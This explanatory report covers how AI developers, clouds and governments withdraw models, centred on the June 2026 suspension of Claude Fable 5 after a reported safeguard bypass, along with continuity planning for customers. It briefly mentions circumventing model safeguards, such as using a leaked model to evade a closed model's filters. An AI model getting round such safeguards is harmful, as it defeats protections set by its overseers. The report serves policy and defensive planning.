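The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides who may order a restriction, what evidence justifies it and what customers can use instead. It also writes the possible measures into its contracts so that customers have agreed to them before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that spread quickly, and human decisions where a fixed threshold could miss the problem.

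The plan covers only models whose developer still controls access. The table adds measures that cloud companies, chip makers and download sites could take. The speeds are rough estimates for the technical step and exclude the time needed to decide.

| What is withdrawn | Who can do it | How fast it works | Who is hit by mistake | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Developer on its own service; host on a third-party cloud | Minutes | Everyone who shares the account | The customer's accounts elsewhere |
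| One feature, such as tool use | Whoever runs the service | Minutes for a switch; weeks for a new classifier | Honest users of the feature | The rest of the model |
| A region | Developer or host | Hours | Travellers and local branches of foreign companies | Users who hide their location |
| A model version | Developer on its own service; each host for its own copy | Hours in an emergency | Every customer of that version | Other versions, and copies on disconnected machines |
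| The decryption key | Whoever runs the key service | When the current key expires | Everyone who uses the affected machines | Copies that somebody has already decrypted and taken |
| The cloud contract | Developer or cloud company | Often weeks or months | All of that cloud's customers for the model | The same model on other hosts |
| The chip licence (proposed) | Chip maker or government | When the current licence expires | Everyone who uses the chips, for any purpose | Chips without the mechanism |
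| Files on a download site | The site, or the developer that posted them | Minutes | Researchers, and programs that fetch the files from the site | Every copy already downloaded |

A measure that affects many people can still be ineffective. Deleting a model's files from a download site affects everyone who wants the model, but people who already have the files can keep using them.

Even suspending a single customer can affect many people, because one account may cover a company's whole staff. In April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly suspended the financial technology company Belo's entire organisation, so its employees lost access to Claude regardless of how each had used it. A developer can reduce this risk by first suspending only the suspicious login or key, and by having a person check the evidence before closing a company's account. The customer also needs a way to appeal that doesn't require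 logging in.

Restricting a feature works well when the danger clearly comes from that feature. If attackers are using a model's web browser to break into websites, the developer can switch off browsing and still let people use the model to write and translate. This fails if the attackers can connect a browser of their own. Regional blocks are easy to apply but inaccurate. A block on one country would stop a Canadian engineer on a business trip there and miss a local user who sends traffic through Canada.

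When a developer withdraws a model version, some software may keep requesting it under another name. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for aliases, fallback rules and outside platforms that might still lead to a suspended model. Ending a contract with one cloud provider leaves a similar gap, because the model stays on the other clouds.

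Exceptions for approved customers can also fail. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to invent attacks that get past the filters of a stronger, closed one. The closed model's developer considers keeping it available only to trusted customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to do this once many products depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either.

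### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when it was suspended, but it was already available through Anthropic's own services and three large cloud providers.

#### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that the government had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself says it had explicit approval.

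That week, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

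Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take them down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic did not comply. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

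#### Why a rule about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes Lutnick's requirement that Anthropic get a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not order a shutdown.

The rule covered people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" principle in export law. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its Chicago office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The letter applied this principle to use of the two models, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

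To obey the letter without cutting off Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, which its ordinary checks do not show. Business accounts are even harder to check, because a request from a company's software usually identifies the company and not the person using it. If an American shop had built a customer service assistant on Fable 5, neither the shop nor Anthropic would have known whether a visitor was American or Portuguese. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

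A regional block would not have been enough either, because foreign nationals in the United States would still have had access. Limiting access to approved American companies would also have broken the rule if any of their foreign employees used the model.

#### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June, Lutnick made the first exception in a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the exception covered the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, which solved the problem of nationality for the organisations on the list. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week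 government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

As a result, the version with fewer safeguards came back before the version designed for the public. This makes sense if the government's main concern was who would use the model, since it could check a list of 100 organisations but not Fable 5's customers.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that the model would return to the company's own services the next day and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Anthropic's services were working by 3:30 p.m. on 1 July, according to 9to5Mac, nearly 19 days after the shutdown.

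Accounts differ on when the model returned to Bedrock. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) described AWS as still working to restore it that week, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a developer used it successfully on 1 July. A successful request is better evidence than a weekly summary, although access may have returned later for some regions or accounts. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry restored the model soon after.

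The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which by the company's own figures blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the reseller Vercel that the model was the same but its classifiers had changed, and suggested setting up another model to answer blocked requests. Customers who had run acceptance tests in early June therefore had good reason to repeat them.

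#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, he relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

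Neither power clearly covers what the letter did. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and a Fable 5 customer receives only answers. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, whereas the letter applied to every foreigner.

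Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also question whether the order could survive a free speech challenge, because American courts have sometimes protected published computer code as speech. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls lasted less than three weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a court would allow.

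Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the procedure at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which formally review applications for export licences, did not formally review the letter, and that Kessler said they didn't have to. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government assesses the risks of frontier models independently. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to all companies.

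#### The arguments over the order

The government's argument is partly about Anthropic's response to the warning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that the administration then acted reluctantly and that its earlier dispute with Anthropic over military use played no part. Lawrence (2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls.

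Officials also wanted time, and one told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Trust had already suffered over the earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. SK Telecom, the company named in other reports, said the suspicion had no basis.

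Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and revealed no capability that other models lacked. In its tests, less capable models found the same software weaknesses. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models it tested could do the same. The order left those models on the market. The company said that withdrawing a model over every such finding would stop all frontier releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent and fair process.

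These are Anthropic's own tests, but outside experts also doubted that the finding was serious. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending their own systems need a model to answer.

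The government had a reasonable case for a short pause. A company with a large investment in Anthropic had reported a weakness in a new and very capable model, and officials could not know within a day how far the weakness extended. But a rule about nationality was a poor way to get that pause, because the bypass worked equally well for Americans. The order stopped the bypass only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a French hospital's security team lost access.

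The two sides eventually settled on narrower measures from O'Brien and colleagues' list, first access for approved organisations and then a stronger filter on one kind of request. On 12 June, Anthropic might have offered to block all cybersecurity work temporarily and leave Fable 5 available for everything else. That might not have satisfied the government, since people who could get past one classifier might also have got past a broader one.

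### Laws that provide for withdrawal

The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release instead of a licensing system. After the suspension, this testing was less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not take part.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for less drastic measures, such as steps to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its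 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have the ability to shut down the largest models in place before training began. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those under the developer's control. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that operated large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut down the resources a customer used to train or run such models.

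A government needs both the法 power to demand a withdrawal, which the EU law gives an authority, and a developer able to carry one out, which SB 1047 would have ensured. In June 2026 the United States had a developer that could switch its models off within hours, but the government's legal power to order this was uncertain. The European process is fairer because the provider can answer the evidence before losing its product, but a dialogue that lasts weeks would be too slow for an attack already under way. A better law would allow an emergency suspension for a few days and require the authority to publish its reasons and defend them before an independent body if it wanted more time.

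Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The bill's supporters could answer that a developer often doesn't know where customers will use a general-purpose model. But his objection is stronger against the bill's shutdown requirement than against its testing requirements, because the harm from switching a model off depends almost entirely on who is using it.

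Neither law can make a withdrawal work on machines the developer cannot reach. In an AI Factory, AWS manages the software remotely and could probably block a model on the day of an order. On an air-gapped machine, the customer would have to switch the model off, unless that copy needed a key that was about to expire.

### Decryption keys that expire

A developer can give a machine a decryption key that expires unless the developer renews it. The developer can then revoke access by not renewing the key, without having to reach the machine or rely on the host's cooperation.

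Suppose a developer's model runs on machines in other companies' buildings, and each machine needs a valid key to run it. Each key lasts 24 hours, and each machine requests a new one every six hours. At noon on Monday, the developer stops renewing the keys of a customer that has broken its contract. That customer's machines received their last keys between 6 a.m. and noon, so they all stop running the model between 6 a.m. and noon on Tuesday, which limits unauthorised use to a day.

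If the key service breaks down at noon on Monday, the same thing happens to all 1,000 machines. Service continues without interruption if engineers repair it before 6 a.m. on Tuesday, but if the repair takes until noon, every honest customer will have lost the model.

If a key lasts for a time *L* and machines renew it at intervals of *r*, a revoked machine keeps running for between *L* − *r* and *L* after the developer stops allowing renewals. Honest customers can keep running through a renewal outage of up to *L* − *r*, but one lasting *L* stops them all. A developer therefore can't give honest customers more time without also giving it to dishonest ones.

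| Key lasts | Renewed every | A revoked machine stops after | Honest customers can survive an outage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 to 30 days | 29 days |

A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by issuing long-lasting keys and also sending an immediate stop command when it revokes access. A cooperative host will obey the command within minutes, and a hostile host that blocks it will still lose access when its key expires. Running a second key service with another cloud company helps with power cuts and network failures, but a bug in software that both services use would stop both, and the second service gives thieves another target.

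The key's lifetime can differ between customers. A hospital with an isolated network might get 30-day keys, which staff bring in on a storage device, while a new customer gets one-day keys. The hospital could then misuse the model for up to 30 days after the developer revoked its access. That may be acceptable if the developer has checked the hospital thoroughly and the model is not unusually dangerous.

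Expiry works only if the machine enforces it. The software has to remove the decrypted weights from memory when the key expires, and it needs a clock that the host cannot turn back. Both require the protected hardware that makes attestation possible. If the host has broken that protection and copied the weights, refusing to renew the key will not stop it from running the model.

### Chips that need a licence to keep working

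Some researchers have proposed building a similar limit into the accelerator itself. In 2024, researchers at RAND described a version called offline licensing. The chip would accept a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that chip and allows a set amount of computation. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner got another licence. The owner could carry the licence to the machine on a storage device, so the chip would not need an internet connection. It would not need a clock either, because the licence would limit computation instead of days.

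The main purpose of renewable licences is to enforce export controls. An ordinary export licence permits a chip to be shipped but gives the government little power over it after delivery. Smugglers could still take a chip with a renewable licence to a forbidden country, but it would work there only until its allowance ran out. The location checks described earlier could help the licensing body decide when to refuse a renewal. The Chip Security Act concentrates instead on detecting that a chip has moved.

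Such a mechanism could also reach people who run open-weight models, whom no developer can cut off. But a chip performs arithmetic without identifying the model it is running. If a data centre rented the same accelerators to a criminal and a cancer researcher, refusing the licence would stop both. The licensing body would also need evidence of the misuse from another source, usually the data centre, which could instead close the criminal's account itself.

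Nvidia opposes any remote means of disabling its chips. In August 2025 it argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit. A stolen signing key would let thieves issue licences for smuggled chips, and an attack on the licensing body could stop renewals for a whole country's data centres. Supporters of remote disabling can reply that phones and cars already accept signed software updates, which carry a similar risk. However, those devices normally keep working when an update fails to arrive.

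Reliability would be a problem even without an attack. Suppose a company uses 10,000 accelerators for one training run, each needs a new licence every month, and 0.1% of renewals fail. About ten chips would stop each month, and a training run can halt when even one chip stops. The company would want to renew each licence well before the old one expired, so that the two overlapped. But a longer overlap would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

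Foreign buyers also have a political objection. Under this system, the United States could slowly shut down their data centres by refusing licences, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed that it was prepared to cut off allies as well as rivals. This would give buyers another reason to choose chips from elsewhere. The system would not cover the millions of accelerators already in use unless their makers could add it through an update that owners could not refuse or reverse.

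Chip licences are better suited to countering smuggling than to withdrawing a particular model or customer. With smuggling, the aim is to stop everything running on the chip. An account suspension or an expiring decryption key is a better way to withdraw a model because it does not interrupt the chip owner's other work.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot cut off their access by closing an account or withholding a key. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

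Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers. In March 2023, somebody put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people continued to share the model and build on it.

Even a very successful recall would leave enough copies for the model to spread again. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked, 1,000 copies remain, and any of their owners can put the files online again. The people who refuse will probably include those who wanted the model for something harmful.

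Removal can still make a dangerous model harder to find. The developer can delete its own files and ask Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, to remove copies uploaded by others. The site can find exact copies by their hashes but would need other methods for quantised or retrained ones. Removal helps most in the first hours, before many people have the files. But it breaks programs that honest users have set up to download the weights at each start, so an organisation that depends on an open-weight model should keep its own copy.

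Cloud companies that offer the model can withdraw it from their services. This cuts off customers who lack the hardware or skill to run it themselves. Compute providers can forbid the model in their terms, but they usually don't know which model a customer is running and would mostly have to act on complaints. The developer can also end the licence, but those who comply will mainly be law-abiding companies.

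The other option is to protect the people and systems that the model could harm. If a downloaded model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, the developer can warn the makers of the affected programs and help them find the flaws first. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the leaked model, the weights are available to defenders too, so the company under attack gets a copy and uses it to train better filters for its own service. This approach works less well for dangers that take years to defend against, such as help with designing a biological weapon.

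For this reason, a developer that plans to publish weights should first offer the model through its own service for several months. If users discover a serious danger in that time, the developer can still restrict a feature or shut the model down. The trial should include tests on modified copies, because people who misuse models may behave differently when nobody can watch them, and some will retrain the weights in ways the service did not allow.

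## Preparing for the loss of a model or its host

Customers can lose a model even if they have followed every rule. The developer may withdraw it because of somebody else's misuse, or the host may have an outage, close the customer's account by mistake or lose a data center. A backup that protects against one of these causes may not help with another, so customers should distinguish between them before paying for a backup.

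Technical failures, such as power cuts and software bugs, are probably the most common reason a model or its host becomes unavailable, and the interruptions they cause are usually the shortest. Most of the other causes had a clear example in 2026.

### Railway's suspended account

Railway, a hosting company for software developers, has more than three million users, who run about 10 million services and databases on it, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). On the evening of 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account, along with many others. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in Railway's *Incident Report* that the suspension was a mistake and came without warning. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google gave no public reason for it, so only Railway's version is available.

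Railway regained access to the account within 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. The suspension had stopped Railway's machines and cut off their disks, and each part had to recover separately. The disks were back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30.

Railway also ran customers' programs on AWS and on its own hardware, and those programs never stopped. But the servers that directed visitors to them got their directory from a system in Google Cloud. When the servers' temporary copies of the directory began to expire, visitors to programs on all three hosts got "not found" errors. Railway had tested its system against the loss of individual machines and data centres, but it still depended on a single account. At least one customer made an emergency move to Microsoft Azure.

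### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also end a service on purpose. In August 2026, SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of owner, and that the proposed date gave the longest notice the contract permitted. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also said it would give Cursor no new models before the shutoff.

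OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not described these protections, so outsiders can't judge whether they address OpenAI's original complaint.

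Cursor could probably have survived losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said they served about 5% of user traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* cites a report that users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts or used the models through Azure or Bedrock. A company whose whole product used one OpenAI model would have had 11 weeks to replace it. Before a sale or merger, a company should therefore check whether its model contracts have a change-of-control clause.

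Developers also routinely retire old models. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that software still requesting these models will get an error. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, will stop working on the same day.

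From 1 December, Google redirects requests for two retiring Gemini 2.5 models to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A customer's software keeps working, but the answers come from a model the customer may never have tested.

### The customer who sued

Customers had no notice when a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June. One of them, a San Jose company called Legion LegalTech that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had been building the model into its products. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada.

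Legion sued the US government on 23 June, 11 days after the shutdown. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving field cannot catch up. It also claimed a contractual right to use the model (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It blamed only the government because, in its view, Anthropic had acted under threat of enforcement.

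Legion had reason to describe its losses strongly because it was asking for an urgent court order, and Anthropic's older models were still available. But the case shows that a lawsuit can do little about an outage. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no judge decided whether the government's order was lawful. One of Legion's lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules.

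The order also interrupted safety work. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access to them.

### Damaged data centres and scarce chips

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third centre, in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate sites meant to keep a service running if one fails. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

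On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. The damage exceeded what its backup design could withstand, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

An attack like this could destroy a customer's logs, test results and fine-tuned models. It could also destroy evidence of misuse, since Bedrock keeps stored prompts in the region where the request ran. It wouldn't destroy a widely hosted model such as Claude, because other regions have copies.

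Customers can avoid this loss by keeping a copy in another region, if the law allows it. The Emirates generally have strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, but they let some organisations move data abroad while AWS worked on repairs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. A bank under similar rules should ask its regulator for this permission in advance.

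A shortage of accelerators is less dramatic, because the host will usually lower quotas, delay requests or refuse to add capacity for a growing customer. The danger is greatest when a shortage coincides with another failure. If a popular model disappears, its customers will all turn to the same few alternatives, and those who haven't reserved capacity may find none left.

The table compares three kinds of backup against these causes.

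| Cause of loss | Same model on a second cloud | Another developer's model | Open weights on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Helps | Helps if it runs on another host | Helps |
| Mistaken suspension by a host | Helps if it does not depend on the closed account | Helps if it does not depend on the closed account | Helps |
| Commercial decision by the developer | Helps only if the second cloud may still sell the model to this customer | Helps | Helps |
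| Government order against a model | Does not help if the order covers every cloud | Helps unless the order covers both models | Helps if the customer already has a copy |
| Physical damage | Helps if it is far away and has the customer's data | Helps if it is far away and has the customer's data | Helps if the machines are somewhere else |
| Chip shortage | Helps only with reserved capacity | Helps only with reserved capacity | Helps if the customer already owns enough chips |

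### How much a second cloud helps

Suppose a cloud service works 99.5% of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so it is down for about 44 of them. If a second cloud is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down together for only about 13 minutes:

$$0.005\times8{,}760\approx44\ \text{hours}\qquad 0.005^2\times8{,}760\approx0.22\ \text{hours}\approx13\ \text{minutes}$$

Now suppose that the developer also has to withdraw the model from every cloud for 18 days once every five years. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted about that long. The frequency is only a guess, because there has been just one such case. The withdrawal adds an average of

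$$\frac{18\times24}{5}\approx86\ \text{hours a year}$$

The second cloud does not reduce these 86 hours. The next table shows the expected downtime for four arrangements, assuming that each developer's model has the same risk of withdrawal, all failures are independent and switching takes no time.

| Arrangement | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One model on one cloud | 130 hours |
| One model on two clouds | 87 hours |
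| Two developers' models on the same cloud | 45 hours |
| Two developers' models, each on a different cloud | 2 hours |

For a customer that can afford only one backup, the best choice on these assumptions is a different model on a different cloud. This holds even if withdrawals are much rarer, because one every 20 years would still add about 22 hours of downtime a year, a hundred times the 13 minutes when both clouds are down.

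The average also doesn't show whether the downtime comes all at once. Ordinary outages might last an hour at a time, which a company's staff can work around. A withdrawal causes all 432 hours of downtime in a row, and a small company might lose its customers in that time.

The two-hour figure is too optimistic because real failures are not fully independent. Railway's programs on AWS became unreachable because of a problem at Google. One government order could also cover two developers' models. If both models in the last row always became unavailable at the same time, the expected downtime would rise from two hours to about 87.

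### Listing dependencies

A continuity plan starts with a list of everything the service needs to work. For the bank that runs its assistant on Claude Platform on AWS and keeps Bedrock as a backup, the list should include the model, the login system, the payment account, the encryption keys, the log storage and the system that routes requests. The bank should record who could withdraw each item and how much notice they would have to give.

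In this exercise, the bank would find that its backup is weak because both connections depend on AWS for login and billing. A mistaken suspension like Railway's would probably cut off both. A connection through Google Cloud would protect the bank against such a suspension and against a failure of Anthropic's own service, but not against an order like the one in June.

The bank also has to find every program that uses the model. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to the suspended models. TecAdmin recommends searching the company's code for model names, then keeping the name in a single setting so that a later change takes one line. This search won't find names in separate configuration files or in products the bank buys. The bank will have to ask the suppliers of those products which models they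 use.

### What each fallback costs in safety

A fallback can keep a service running but remove some of its protections. The table shows what happens to three of them.

| Fallback | Safety classifiers | Records for misuse review | Usage conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on a second cloud | Stay if the developer requires them on every cloud | Old records stay with the first host | Developer's rules stay; the host's terms change |
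| Older model on the same cloud | May be different or less strict | May stop | Mostly stay |
| Another developer's model | New developer or host provides its own | New developer's or host's rules apply | New developer's rules apply |
| Open weights on the customer's own machines | Only those the customer installs | Only those the customer keeps | The licence and the customer's own rules |

Moving the same model to a second cloud changes the least, but it interrupts monitoring. If a bank employee has triggered six alerts on the first cloud, the second cloud starts counting from zero unless the bank passes on the information.

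An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest replacement. Its answers may be worse, but a less capable model gives less help to a criminal who gets past its safeguards. On Bedrock, switching from Fable 5 to an older Claude model also ends the storage of traffic for misuse review. An older model has less time left before retirement. For example, a plan that named o3 as the fallback in spring 2026 will stop working on 11 December, when o3 is retired.

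A rival's model provides a backup if the first developer ends access to its own, but it may refuse different requests and call tools differently. Its developer may also forbid uses that the first one allowed. A hospital would need a contract with the new supplier for handling patient records, and should agree it in advance.

A customer that keeps open weights on its own machines as a fallback can continue using the model despite any commercial decision and most government orders. However, it must then do all the safety work itself, while its staff are already dealing with an emergency. It should therefore install a classifier, logins and logging when it first downloads the model. It can also limit the emergency service, for example by restricting it to staff or by letting the model draft payments but not send them.

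For some tasks, the safest fallback is to do without a model. If a hospital uses AI to sort urgent messages from patients, nurses could take over for a few days. The hospital would need a list of nurses to call in who know how to do the work.

A customer can keep some protections whenever it switches models or hosts by running those protections itself. The bank could record every prompt and answer in its own storage, check them with its own classifier and make its staff accept one set of rules for all models. But these protections must not depend on a single host, or that host's failure would stop both the main model and the fallback. The bank should also back up the record of who has accepted the rules. Railway's records were reset in the outage, and it had to ask users to accept its terms again.

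### Testing, switching and returning

The bank should run the full acceptance tests on the fallback before an emergency, while it can still collect reference answers from the main model.

The plan also needs a trigger for switching. For technical failures, the switch can be automatic, for example when more than a fifth of requests fail for five minutes. The program should count usable answers rather than success codes, since a refusal or an empty answer can come with a success code.

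A refusal should not trigger the same switch. If the software sent every blocked request to an open-weight model without classifiers, an attacker could reach that model just by getting blocked. Some services send blocked requests to another model, which is reasonable if that model has suitable safeguards.

A person needs to decide whether to switch to the fallback after a suspension or a government order. If the developer has suspended the bank's account for suspected misuse, somebody must first find out whether a thief has been using it, because switching would give the thief a new connection. A lawyer should check whether a government order also covers the fallback. The plan should name the person who decides and a deputy who can act at night.

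A rehearsal should cut off the main service completely for a limited group of users, and it has to last long enough for failures to appear. Railway's temporary directory copies kept some services reachable for up to an hour after the suspension, so a ten-minute exercise would have suggested that its other hosts could manage without Google. The rehearsal should use the fallback's real login and quota at a busy time of day. If staff take four hours to find the password, the bank will be down for at least four hours, even if the availability calculation gives a shorter time.

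Returning to the original service can cause a second failure. When Railway's systems came back, they sent so many requests to the code-sharing site GitHub that GitHub limited them, which blocked some users from logging in. Railway had to pause new software releases and then work through the backlog gradually. A customer returning to a model should likewise send it a small share of requests first and increase that share in stages.

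The restored service may also have changed, as Fable 5's had by July, so the bank should test it again before moving everyone back. It should then close temporary accounts, cancel emergency permissions and move the fallback's logs into its main records so reviewers can see what users did during the outage.

### Rules that make moving easier

Customers are more likely to prepare a fallback if moving is cheap. Since 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for the switch, even for transferring the data. A customer that uses two clouds at once may still have to pay for moving data between them.

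The Act also requires companies that rent out basic infrastructure to take reasonable steps to help a customer get equivalent results on the new service. Providers of more complete services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a format that other software can read.

These rules probably cover managed model services such as Bedrock, but they don't make a model portable. The right to export data excludes the provider's trade secrets, so a departing bank could take its prompts and settings but not Claude's weights. The deadlines suit planned moves and would not have helped anyone on 12 June, when access to Fable 5 ended within hours. The Act also doesn't oblige a developer to keep supplying customers, although it gives them a right to leave.

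In June 2026, the European Commission made proposals on technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to run important digital services without depending on foreign suppliers. In 2025, it had said it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Legislative proposals need approval from the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

More European data centres would help if an American cloud company failed or closed an account by mistake, but they would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever the model ran. To withstand such an order, Europe would need a model it could run without an American developer's consent. That could be a European developer's model or an open-weight one, although the chips might still come from the United States.

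A country that required all copies of its data to stay within its borders could lose them all in one war, which is presumably why the United Arab Emirates made exceptions.

#### Dependence and control

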